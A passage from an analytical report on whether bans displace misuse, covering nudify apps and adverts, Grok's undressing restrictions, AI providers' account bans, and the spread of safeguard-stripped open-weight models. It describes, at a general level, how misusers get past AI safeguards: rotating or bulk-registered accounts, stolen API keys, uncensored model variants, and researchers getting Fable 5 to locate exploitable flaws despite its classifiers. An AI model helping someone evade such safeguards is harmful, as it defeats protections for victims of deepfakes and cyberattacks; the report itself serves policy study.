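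It is too early to tell whether the prosecutions have deterred anyone else. Medeiros and colleagues found that in the second half of 2025, many 4chan users knew about the laws and were not worried by them. Some took precautions, including one who wrote about sharing through private groups on an encrypted messaging app because "that isn't technically covered in the law". But all of these comments predate the first conviction.

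No study seems to have measured how the removal duties, the domain seizure or the prosecutions affected the number of deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end almost eight months before the duties began, and they found no sign that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down. Anyone who repeats their work with 2026 data will have trouble, as they did, separating the effects of events that happened close together, because the domain seizure came only about three weeks after the removal duties took effect.

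## Do app-store and advertising bans stop nudify tools?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duties apply only after a picture has been made. App stores and advertising platforms could act earlier by keeping pupils from finding nudify tools. Outside investigators spent much of 2026 checking whether Apple, Google and Meta enforced their bans on nudify apps and adverts, and mostly found that enforcement was late and incomplete.

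### Three counts of apps

*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* was the January check by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group that investigates large technology companies. Its researchers searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and added apps from a list that the news channel CNBC shared. They then asked the apps to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. They searched again for two later reports, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) in October.

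| Month | Where the researchers looked | Nudify apps found | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Top results for terms such as "nudify", plus CNBC's list | 55 on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store, with 38 in both | Google 31, Apple 27 or 28 |
| April | First ten results for seven terms | 20 on Google Play and 18 on the App Store | Google 7, Apple 15 |
| October | First 15 results for 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 across both stores | Some apps in both stores |

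The searches were different each time, so these counts don't show that the number of apps fell and then rose. April's seven terms could return at most 140 results across the two stores. October's 14 terms could return up to 285, even though the stores had blocked several of the terms, and most of the new terms were ordinary ones such as "AI photo editor" and "AI try on". The wider October search could find more apps even if the number in the stores hadn't changed.

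The stores made the most blatant apps harder to find. In March, ISD searched both stores using terms commonly used to promote nudify apps and found many such apps. When it repeated the searches in June, it found none. By October, both stores were blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", and Apple was also blocking "AI NSFW" ("not safe for work"). Of the seven terms the researchers used in April, only two still worked in Apple's store and three in Google's.

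That largely explains why ISD found nothing in June and the Tech Transparency Project found 135 apps four months later. The October apps came up under search terms that still worked, most of them generic. The stores had dealt with apps labeled as nudify tools, but not with every photo editor that could undress someone in a photo. ISD warned in its report that keyword filtering would miss these editors.

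Blocking the search terms may still have deterred some people. In April, both stores ran adverts for nudify apps in their search results, and Apple's search suggestions led to nine more such apps. A pupil who searched for "nudify" in October found nothing, and would have had to guess that an app marketed for face-swapping could do what he wanted. He might have given up, or searched the web for the same word and found a nudify site on the first page. Nobody has measured how many people did either.

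Some developers changed their apps rather than have them removed. Three apps that had made nudes in January no longer did so when the Tech Transparency Project retested them for its April report, although they would still put the woman in a bikini. These developers also sell ordinary photo and video editing, so they have a legitimate business to lose if a store expels them. The Tech Transparency Project counts bikini pictures as undressing, so its totals can miss this kind of improvement.

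A filter on the developer's servers also has an advantage over removing an app from stores, because it affects every user at once. Removal stops new downloads but doesn't disable installed copies, which can still reach the developer's servers. In October, apps that Apple and Google had removed kept working on the test phones. Even thorough removal might therefore reduce misuse only gradually, as people replace their phones or lose interest.

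San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent letters on 16 July demanding that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). California prohibits knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding, the creation of sexual deepfakes without consent. The letters gave the companies 28 days to respond and warned of civil penalties, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), which summarises reporting by TechCrunch. Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. The legal threat may matter more than the 13 apps, because liability gives stores a reason to look for such apps before a watchdog reports them.

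### What the download figures measure

The 135 apps in the October count had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, according to AppMagic, an app analytics company. The apps in the April count had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. These totals cover all uses of the apps, which include video makers and photo editors that many customers presumably use for holiday pictures. A few very popular editors can make the total enormous even if hardly anyone uses them to undress people, so the more than tenfold increase in six months doesn't show that misuse grew as much.

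The $3.9 billion is what customers spent on the apps for every purpose, and the stores' share of in-app purchases is at most 30 percent. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made from nudify apps. The number of apps is a better measure than the money because it at least shows how easily someone can get a tool, though not how many people used one to make a nude picture.

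### Apps with two faces

In November, journalists reported on research by AI Forensics, the non-profit that had tested image tools on Hugging Face, into a network of apps that had passed the stores' checks by hiding what they did. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, says the network includes more than 400 apps and websites and that the researchers traced it to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

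The disguise relies on the web pages that many apps display. A store's reviewers approve the app, but the developer controls these pages, and can change them later or show different ones to different visitors. One app offered new hairstyles and outfits to anyone who installed it from Google Play in the usual way, but people who arrived through an advert on Meta's platforms could see a page for making sexual pictures. Another app claimed to make pet portraits. Apple said that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers had switched the web content afterwards.

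*日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) reports that researchers found records of 444 apps in the network, but these were not all in the stores at the same time. On 11 September, 27 were available on Google Play and 21 on the App Store. Apple removed 19 after WIRED, a technology magazine, sent it their web addresses. Google had already removed most of those on Google Play before WIRED asked.

This is circumvention, since the customers still get the tool from an app store. The operators also depend on advertising, because someone who found the hairstyle app by browsing Google Play would see only hairstyles, and few people would reach the hidden page without adverts. A strict advertising ban could have disabled much of this network even if the stores had noticed nothing. The stores' own reviewers can also find such apps by clicking on the adverts.

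Apple changed its developer rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the group's findings. The new wording names non-consensual intimate imagery and is stricter about hidden features. It is too early to know how well Apple will enforce it.

### Meta's adverts

Meta promised in June 2025 to get better at detecting adverts for nudify apps, shortly after CBS found hundreds of them on its platforms, according to NCOSE's *Meta Pledges Action After Hundreds of Nudifying App Ads Exposed*. Meta also sued a developer in Hong Kong. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) counted more than 25,000 such adverts in all of 2025, and its later audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found at least 11,000 more in 2026.

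The drop from 25,000 to 11,000 is weak evidence of progress because the second figure is a minimum and covers only part of the year. AI Forensics matched more than 84,000 adverts since January to the disguised network alone. It matters more that 5,909 of the 11,000 adverts promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have blocked these by checking new adverts against a list it already had, although an operator who invents a new name each week is hard to catch.

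Thousands of other adverts came through one of Meta's official partners. Meta's services are blocked in China, so Chinese companies buy space on them through 11 authorised agencies. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads* examined 210 Facebook pages whose adverts in the EU named one of these agencies, GatherOne, as the advertiser and payer. The researchers confirmed that 43 of the pages ran more than 7,600 adverts for apps that could undress women. Meta had removed adverts from 179 of the 210 pages, but at least two dozen pages kept advertising afterwards. One page ran another 340 adverts after Meta removed an advert for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation.

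Removing an advert achieves little if people have already seen it. The adverts the group found between April and June came down only after Meta had shown them to users, according to Daily Herald's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI 'Nudify' Ads from China, Report Says*. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reported in September that Meta took days to remove adverts containing AI-made images of child sexual abuse, many of them for nudify apps. GatherOne told journalists it would stop opening new advertising accounts for nudify and face-swap services.

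Meta took broader action against the disguised network, targeting 11,600 advertising accounts linked to its web addresses and barring 209 apps from advertising. The number of accounts suggests that the operators treat each one as disposable, so closing them one at a time would barely inconvenience them. Barring an app from advertising is more promising because a replacement app has to pass a store's review.

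Even if Meta blocked every paid advert, operators could still promote their tools in other ways. Some already pay commission to anyone who brings in customers. One site advertises a rate of up to 40 percent of revenue and claims to have paid out more than $2.6 million. ISD found that 3,674 accounts on X had promoted a single tool more than 7,000 times, often in identical words. On TikTok, users said they received free credits for each video they posted about a tool.

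### How visitors reach nudify websites

People can also reach nudify tools without app stores or adverts. The 181 websites in ISD's survey together had more than 40 million visitors a month on average between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had over 9 million. Someone who used three of the sites was probably counted three times. For the ten busiest sites, ISD used Similarweb estimates to break down 161 million visits over three months by where they came from.

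| Source of the visit | Visits (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, such as typing the address | 84.5 | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 40.3 | 25.0% |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% |
| Social media | 5.8 | 3.6% |
| Display adverts | 4.4 | 2.7% |

If every social platform blocked links to these ten sites and nobody could buy display adverts for them, the sites would directly lose about 10 million of their 161 million visits, or 6 percent. Links from Facebook and Instagram account for only about 0.5 percent of visits. YouTube sent more than twice as many visitors as those two combined, although its rules also prohibit directing people to sexually explicit sites. By the same calculation, search engines could remove four times as many visits as the social media and display advert bans combined.

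The 6 percent probably understates what such a ban could do, because it counts visits and not how people first heard of a site. If each of those 10 million visits was somebody's first, and each person came back four times by typing the address, Similarweb would count the return visits as "direct", even though none would have happened without the first. Adverts and social media would then be responsible for about 51 million visits, almost a third of the total. Someone who sees an advert and later searches for the site's name would be counted under search. Analytics companies also tend to label a visit "direct" when they can't tell where it came from, which can include visits from links in private messages.

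The ten busiest sites may also need advertising less than most, because they have had time to build up returning customers. In January 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram ads send this nudify site 90 percent of its traffic* described a site that depended heavily on adverts, which its operator bought through a series of fake Facebook pages. A ban that Meta enforced properly might have put that site out of business while barely affecting the largest ones. None of these figures includes adverts that send people to an app store, as many of those on Meta's platforms did.

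On the other hand, some people who would have clicked on an advert would find a site anyway. A pupil who has heard about nudify tools from his friends, for example, can use a search engine. The true effect of a perfect ban could therefore be below 6 percent or several times higher, depending mainly on how many customers had not intended to make a fake until they saw an advert.

Thorn, a child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in late 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). The few who admitted making deepfake nudes said they had found the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. This suggests that all three lead users to the tools, but the group was too small to show how much each contributes.

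Chad Steel, a digital forensics researcher at George Mason University, told Bloomberg in July 2026 that action by app stores and social media may have limited impact because many teenagers already know how to reach these services through websites and messaging apps. That is plausible, especially for existing users. But his survey, *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), covered apps, websites and other software together, so it can't show how many teenagers depended on an app store.

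### The limits on Grok

X's restrictions on Grok, the chatbot built into the social network, are the clearest example of a company closing a channel. Around the end of 2025, users began asking Grok, in public replies to women's photographs, to undress the women. X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women by 22 January, according to Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one third of teens*.

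ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most dated from the two weeks or so before 11 January. The count was about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, and by then Grok seemed to be refusing. Some of the fall may have had nothing to do with the safeguards, because the peak had passed before they began and press coverage was at its height at the same time. The fad might have faded anyway. Grok's apparent refusals are better evidence that the safeguards worked, since people were still asking for the pictures.

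Other routes to the same model stayed open longer. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's own app for its April report, the app refused to undress anyone. But another company's app that used Grok to make images produced a topless picture on request. Its developer said he hadn't known Grok could do this, and tightened the settings. WIRED also found dozens of nudified pictures and videos on Grok's website after xAI, the company behind Grok, promised restrictions. Since Grok is a hosted model, xAI could have applied the same refusal to every request, whichever app or page it came from.

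There seem to be no data on where people went after Grok refused them. ISD's visitor numbers for nudify sites are averages for December to March, so they combine the weeks before and after the restrictions and can't show a jump in late January. Similarweb produces monthly estimates, so someone could check this with existing data.

There is some reason to think many of these users did not switch. Grok was free until 9 January and needed no new account, and the picture appeared directly under the woman's post. ISD concluded that many of the requests were meant to humiliate her in front of an audience. A nudify site can make the same picture, but the user has to find the site, upload her photograph and post the result himself, at more risk to his account. The extra effort and risk would probably deter someone joining a crowd more than someone with a grudge against her.

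### Displacement or weak enforcement?

There is plenty of evidence from 2026 that nudify operators evaded app-store and advertising bans, but almost none on whether the bans pushed customers to other services. Some operators disguised their apps and replaced their advertising accounts. Many others didn't need to hide, because the app-store and advertising companies had failed to act on what they already knew. In October, a 13-year-old's account could still download dozens of nudify apps. With apps that easy to get, few customers had a reason to switch to a website, so the websites' continued popularity is not evidence that the bans displaced anyone.

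The bans can still have some effect. Within a few months, the stores made dedicated nudify apps hard to find by name, and some general-purpose developers added filters after one critical report. The apps that remained increasingly came from developers who either hadn't bothered to add a filter or had taken steps to avoid detection, and the second group's apps will be harder to remove. Grok's restrictions come closest to a test of displacement, because one company controlled the tool and mostly enforced its rule, but nobody seems to have tracked where the users went.

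There isn't a reliable baseline for the harm either. In Steel's survey of 557 American teenagers in January 2025, 36 percent said that someone had made a fake nude of them without their consent. In Thorn's survey three months earlier, 6 percent of teenagers said they had been victims of deepfake nudes. The surveys used different questions, and only about one in nine parents approached for Steel's survey agreed to let their child take part, so his sample may be unusual. A regulator who compared either survey with a new one that used different questions could find a large rise or fall when nothing had changed.

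A better test would use the difference between the two stores. Apple removed about twice as many apps as Google in April, blocked one more search term, and has now tightened its rules. If Apple enforces its rules more strictly than Google, iPhone users will lose access to nudify apps that remain available on Android. Researchers could then compare visits to nudify websites from the two kinds of phone before and after the apps are removed. If visits rose only among iPhone users, that would be good evidence that people who lose an app go to a website instead, and the size of the rise would show how many do.

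## Do bans by AI providers push misusers to open-weight models?

Grok's safeguards applied to all its users, but a company that hosts an AI model can also act against a single customer. Some people return under other names after AI companies ban them, and anyone can download a model that refuses very little. It is much less clear whether bans cause people to switch to such models, because nobody seems to have published data tracking banned users from hosted models to open-weight ones.

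### What a provider can do

A provider can refuse a request, keep a record of it, close the account, or block a whole country. Anthropic combined several of these measures when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and stop the model from answering if the request looks like part of a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block some probably harmless requests so that a disguised attack is less likely to get through. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which gives its staff time to study how people got around the safeguards.

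When the classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In effect, the company moves the misuse to another model it runs, where it can still see what the user asks. If it bans him instead, it stops helping him but can no longer see his requests.

Strict filters can drive away legitimate users. Anthropic admits that the classifier it added at the end of June flags more harmless coding requests than before. A security researcher whose ordinary work keeps triggering it has good reason to try another company or run an open-weight model, so wider use of open-weight models doesn't necessarily mean more misuse.

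Country blocks have a different weakness, because they depend on the provider knowing where its customers are. Customers can hide their location with a VPN, as many of Pornhub's visitors probably did.

### How banned users come back

AI companies publish threat reports about misuse that they have detected and stopped. Most of the evasion in these reports is circumvention. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. The report also describes several accounts that OpenAI closed and attributed to one Russian-speaking operator, who was developing malware and hiding his location behind proxy servers. He may have opened some of these accounts as spares before he lost any. Someone with several accounts loses little when a company closes one, as Meta found with the operators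 who advertised nudify apps.

Other misusers have automated the process. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes software that registers accounts in bulk and moves from one to the next, and intermediary services that give users anonymous access to the paid versions of AI models. A provider may see only the intermediary's accounts, so closing one doesn't reveal who sent the requests and may barely inconvenience them. However, Google says these users want to get around usage limits and exploit free trials, so some would presumably do the same even if no company banned anyone, because it is cheaper.

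The Google group also examined Android malware that sends a description of the victim's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and receives instructions on where to tap. To use the model, the malware needs an API key, a code that identifies the customer's account. Its designers evidently prepared for a ban, because they built in a way to replace the key remotely without reinstalling the malware. Nudify operators similarly tell their users what to do after a removal.

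A misuser can also steal somebody else's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took API keys while breaking into victims' systems and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the key belonged to a genuine customer, identity checks on new customers would not have prevented this, and Anthropic had to recognise the misuse from the requests themselves.

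### Using more than one provider

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding misusers who worked with several AI models. A Russian operation, for example, had ChatGPT write prompts for generating videos, apparently for use in other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one model.

These cases are weaker evidence of substitution than they may appear. A group that turned to a rival for video because ChatGPT refused would look the same to OpenAI as one that had always used ChatGPT for text and the rival for video. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know which tools each group used before and after the refusal, but OpenAI can see only what happens on its own servers.

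An attempted attack that Google uncovered shows how little a provider can learn about use elsewhere. Criminals were planning to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular program for managing computers. Google obtained their code, which contained long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written code. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped to find and exploit the flaw, and does not believe it was Gemini, but it didn't name another model. The criminals could have used a rival's hosted model or run an open-weight model on their own machine.

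Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing what they know. In the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI called itself "only one part of the world of AI" and welcomed the reports from Google and Anthropic. If the three compared their records of the same operation, they could follow it from one hosted model to another. They would still lose track of it if it moved to a model run on a private computer, unless the people involved left traces elsewhere, such as forum messages.

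For the same reason, threat reports can't show how rare such moves are. A fraudster who left ChatGPT for good after a ban and now runs his own model would never appear in a later OpenAI report. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, and that they are not typical misuse.

Anthropic's September report raises the possibility that misusers move between the company's own models. Nearly all the misuse it covers, which Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The strongest models, Fable and Mythos, appear in only one case, in which somebody used a model's answers to train another model. Fable's stronger safeguards may have led attackers to use Opus instead. But Fable had been publicly available for only about two of those nine months, so attackers may have kept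 using the models they already knew.

### The supply of modified models

Someone who gives up on hosted models can download an open-weight model that someone else has modified to stop it refusing requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) has the largest count of such models. It searched Hugging Face for text models with labels such as "uncensored" and found 8,608 repositories (model download pages). The researchers then tested 20 representative modified models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. These models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models.

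Small modified models, which are easier to run at home, were sometimes as compliant as much larger ones. More than half of the models in the count came in a file format designed for ordinary computers. But the compliance rate only measures how often a model complies with requests, and its answers may still be poor. A small model may write a convincing scam message but fail at a difficult piece of code.

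The count of 8,608 is only a rough guide to the supply. The search terms included "roleplay", which people also use for models that write ordinary fiction, and the researchers kept doubtful cases. But they would have missed altered models without any of the labels, and they left out image generators.

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. New software and better models are a simpler explanation for this growth in supply than bans, though bans could have contributed. The software automates the alteration, which once took an expert and can now take a few minutes. The underlying open-weight models also became more capable over the same period, so more people had a reason to want an altered version.

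Download figures don't settle the question either, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and someone who runs a model on a newly rented machine each day may download it every time. But 5 percent of the accounts that offered these models received over 60 percent of the downloads, so Hugging Face could disrupt much of the supply by closing a small number of accounts, at least until other people uploaded the same files. The developer of one popular alteration tool told NPR that he was already working to keep it available if the large sites removed such models.

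Running a modified model still takes some effort, because few companies offer one as a hosted service. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many providers. A person who wanted to use another uncensored model would have needed a suitable computer, either their own or a rented one.

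### Evidence that people switch

NPR found only anecdotes about how people use modified models. Several X users said they had made pornography with them. Someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. A user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards so he could use AI for scam calls, and another recommended a tool for altering open-weight models.

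Of these anecdotes, the forum exchange comes closest to documenting a switch. A safeguard had apparently hindered the user, and somebody suggested an open-weight model instead. Nobody knows whether he followed the advice, and he may not have had an account that could be banned. The other anecdotes don't show what the people had used before.

Price can also explain a move to open weights. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, the same task cost about $6 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $15 with Claude Opus 4.6. A fraud gang that sends millions of messages might choose the cheaper model even if every provider were willing to serve the gang. If the gang switched to GLM-5.2 after a ban, an evaluator would need to know whether it had already been planning to switch.

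How often misusers switch to open-weight models probably varies among the types that the motorcycle theft example helped to distinguish. A man who asks a chatbot for a threatening message in a rage is unlikely to install a model before he calms down, though he might try another chatbot. A fraud gang can pay someone to install a model once and then use it for years. The threat reports suggest that even organised groups often prefer to return to hosted models, using new accounts or stolen keys. Hosted models are usually better, and users don't need their own equipment to run them.

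### How far behind are open-weight models?

If banned users switch to open-weight models, the harm they can do depends on how capable those models are. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the leading open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had put the lag at six to ten months.

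AISI used two kinds of test, 70 short tasks and a set of simulated attacks on computer networks. The short tasks, such as finding a flaw in software, ranged from beginner to expert level. The main simulated attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
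| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |

The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model on each kind of test, and DeepSeek's model was further behind on the longer kind. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the results apply only to cyber tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also measured other abilities. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

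Progress is uneven, so open-weight models that lag by a few months can be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November, but AISI declined to predict whether this would happen.

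The next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not match the leading closed models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best closed models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed reported.

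The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models, which neither a banned user nor an ordinary customer can do. If a hosted model would refuse every step of an attack, a weaker model that agrees to help is more useful to an attacker. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so a user might not need an altered version.

A model's size is a greater obstacle for individuals. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), far more than an ordinary home computer can load into memory. The small models that run on a laptop are less capable, so AISI's estimate of four to seven months doesn't apply to them. Someone who wants to use GLM-5.2 without a provider watching has to buy expensive machines or rent them from a cloud company, which can refuse.

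### Which harms a weaker model limits

A delay of a few months helps defenders against cyberattacks. If they can use the strongest closed models first, they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare.

Many other harms don't require a new model. A phishing email that fooled people last year will probably still fool some of them, so a scammer who loses access to GPT-5.5 loses little by using an older open-weight model. The lag offers almost no protection against fake nudes, because open-weight models have made convincing ones for years and a targeted classmate can't use the extra time to make her photographs safe. The lag might still limit how long or how lifelike a fake video can be.

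Misusers can also combine models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites an experiment in which researchers had a modified model draft malicious software and a stronger, restricted model refine it. The weaker model's limits then hold a misuser back only on the parts of a job that the stronger model refuses as harmful.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government tried to stop foreigners from using two hosted models, and a few days later a Chinese company released a strong open-weight model. Anthropic had released the hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic received a Commerce Department order on 12 June to stop any foreign national from using either model.

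Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Checking internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address suggests a person's location, not their nationality.

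The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. It says that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the order could not have prevented this misuse, because anyone it shut out could have got the same help from another model.

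The Chinese company Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers on 13 June and published the weights on 16 June. The order can't have led Z.ai to build the model, because training a model of that size takes more than four days. Foreign customers who wanted the strongest available replacement for Fable had better choices than GLM-5.2, all of them hosted models. The order left Anthropic's other models available, including Opus 4.8, and customers could also use GPT-5.5. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which dates from February.

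Some customers may still have moved to GLM-5.2 because no government could take it away from them. Nobody has published figures on this. Downloads of GLM-5.2 in late June would be poor evidence, because an exciting new model attracts many downloads anyway. It would help to compare them with downloads of Z.ai's previous release, GLM-5.1, in its first two weeks, when no such order was in force.

The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Within three weeks, the government had taken a hosted model offline worldwide, obtained a change to its safeguards, and allowed it back. The government could not have done the same with GLM-5.2 after 16 June, because anyone who had downloaded that model could keep using the original version.

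### Who shapes the misuse of video models?

Chinese companies also make some of the most popular open-weight video models. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a small number of developers and sharing sites shape how easily people can make sexual deepfake videos. In late 2025 they searched Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai's material for ten popular families of open-weight video models, and counted how often each appeared in sexual and non-sexual results.

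Alibaba's Wan 2.x family led by far on Civitai and the archive, with 62 percent of the sexual results among models and 41 percent of the non-sexual ones. On Reddit, it had 40 percent of the sexual results, behind Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion with 46 percent. Their shares of the non-sexual results there were much smaller, at 16 and 24 percent respectively. Wan 2.x also accounted for 94 percent of the sexual videos that Kamachee and colleagues counted on Civitai, but it accounted for 91 percent of the other videos there too, so on that measure it was popular for both kinds. The sexual results include videos of people who don't exist or who consented. Kamachee and colleagues assume that people make deepfakes with the same models, which is plausible but untested.

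This concentration shows which models people chose from the ten available, but not what they would have done without Wan 2.x. They might have given up, or they might have used the next best model, as joyriders would have taken another motorcycle if only one brand had been hard to steal.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI released in November 2022, provides a partial test because the company removed pornography from its training data. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models for sexual content on Civitai that hobbyists had built from the first version of Stable Diffusion, but only 186 built from the second. They consider this a success for filtering training data.

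Most of that difference is not specific to sexual content. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual models was 0.49 for the first version and 0.20 for the second. These figures imply that hobbyists built about 76,000 non-sexual models from the first version and about 930 from the second, so they had largely rejected the second version for ordinary pictures too. For each non-sexual model, they still built about 60 percent fewer sexual models from the filtered second version. The filter may also have made the second version less popular, since users complained that this version was bad at nudity, celebrities and artists' styles.

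The filter also did little to end misuse of the first version, because people who were satisfied with it could keep using it. It only prevented the new model from making sexual deepfakes easier or better. Developers of later video models are now in the same position because of Wan 2.x. If they filter their training data well, they can keep their improvements from making deepfakes better, but they can't stop people from making deepfakes of today's quality.

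Filtering can also fail. Alibaba reported that it had scored its training data for sexual content and removed what was inappropriate, yet Wan 2.x became the leading model for sexual video on Civitai. Alibaba gave few details and did not answer the researchers' questions, so it is unclear whether the filter was weak or hobbyists trained the ability back in. None of the ten developers reported testing whether such retraining would undo their safeguards.

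Kamachee and colleagues answer the objection that it is too late to act by pointing out that many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who are easy to discourage. They also cite research finding that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find the films. As with the British piracy blocks, the comparison is imperfect because deepfakes have no lawful substitute. The argument about teenagers is stronger, because a pupil won't train a video model himself. If sharing sites stopped offering ready-made versions with instructions, he would need somebody else to run one for him.

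Sharing sites provide much of that convenience. Civitai reported that users trained 446,000 add-ons with its tools in 2024. Each add-on adapts a general model to a particular style, subject or person. After Civitai banned models of real people, users moved such models to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules also prohibited them, but it left some up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

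That episode is clear evidence that the models moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, but not that their users followed. Nobody has published how many people used the models on Civitai before the ban and on Hugging Face after it. Hugging Face was also slow to enforce its own rule, so we can't infer from the episode what would happen if both sites removed the models promptly. Prompt removal would mainly affect newcomers, since an operator who already has a copy of a model can keep running it.

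## What do sanctions evasion and chip smuggling show?

Evading export controls on AI chips should be harder than finding a banned model on another website, because a smuggler has to buy every chip and get it across a border, while anyone can copy a model file in minutes. But the buyers have far more money and patience than a pupil who wants a fake nude. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) describes a company in eastern China that ordered about 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia helped it set up a local company to act as the buyer, and some weeks later the chips went on to China.

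Unlike the joyriders who gave up because they had no helmet, buyers like this one lose little by waiting a few weeks. Some are buying for a government. Russia's wartime procurement, for instance, relies on brokers and on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, according to RUSI's *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia’s War Machine*. (RUSI is a British defence think tank.)

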